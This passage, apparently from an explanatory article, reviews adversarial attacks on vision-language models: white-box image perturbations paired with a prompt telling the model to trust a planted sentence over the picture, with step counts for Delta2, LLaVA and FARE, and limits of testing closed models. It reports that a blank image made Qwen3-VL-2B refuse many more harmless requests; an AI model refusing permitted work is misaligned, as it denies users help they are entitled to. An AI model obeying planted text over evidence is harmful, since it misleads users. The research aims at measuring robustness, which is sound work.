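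The difference was much larger in a second test, in which the attacker had each model's weights and tried to force a wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. The prompt included a sentence with the right answer and told the model to trust it over the picture. McDonald and colleagues repeated the sentence up to five times as a crude substitute for longer reasoning. With very large perturbations of up to 64/255, the number of attack steps needed rose from 25 to 63 for Delta2, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for ordinary LLaVA. FARE gained little at that size. At 16/255, closer to the perturbations used in its training, the number of steps rose from 19 to 27, as the hypothesis predicts.

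At the larger budget, successful attacks on Delta2 visibly changed the picture, for example by making a football look more like a cube. Some of Delta2's wrong answers about these altered pictures were partly right.

The most relevant evidence on whether reasoning helps comes from InternVL 3.5, an open model trained to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues found that thousands of tokens of reasoning made it significantly more accurate on attacked photographs only after they had adversarially trained its image encoder. Kelly and colleagues found that even without an attack, extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with mathematical ones.

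### What outsiders can learn about a closed system

A successful attack proves that a closed system is vulnerable, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is robust. The photographs used on o1-v targeted other models, so 39% is not an upper limit on what an attacker with access to its weights could achieve. Many defences for ordinary classifiers looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically against them.

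Outsiders also can't tell which part of a system produced a result. Vankadaru and DuTell found that three open models shrink every picture to 224 or 336 pixels a side, which removes most of the blur or noise added to the full-size version. Someone testing a closed model that does the same could mistake the effect of resizing for robustness.

Refusals are just as ambiguous. The identity test did not fool GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they decline to name anyone, but altered photographs of historical events fooled both. A refusal also does not prove that a model detected a blank picture. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a blank picture to harmless written requests raised the refusal rate of Qwen3-VL-2B from 40.0% to 74.1%, but an ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect in most of the models tested.

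Companies also replace their models every few months, so the figures for GPT 5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 may not hold for their successors. Researchers can test a new version on the same altered photographs, but if those don't fool it, newly altered ones still may. The attack that changes a model's confidence but not its answer is harder to repeat because it requires the model's weights, which only the developer has if the model is closed.
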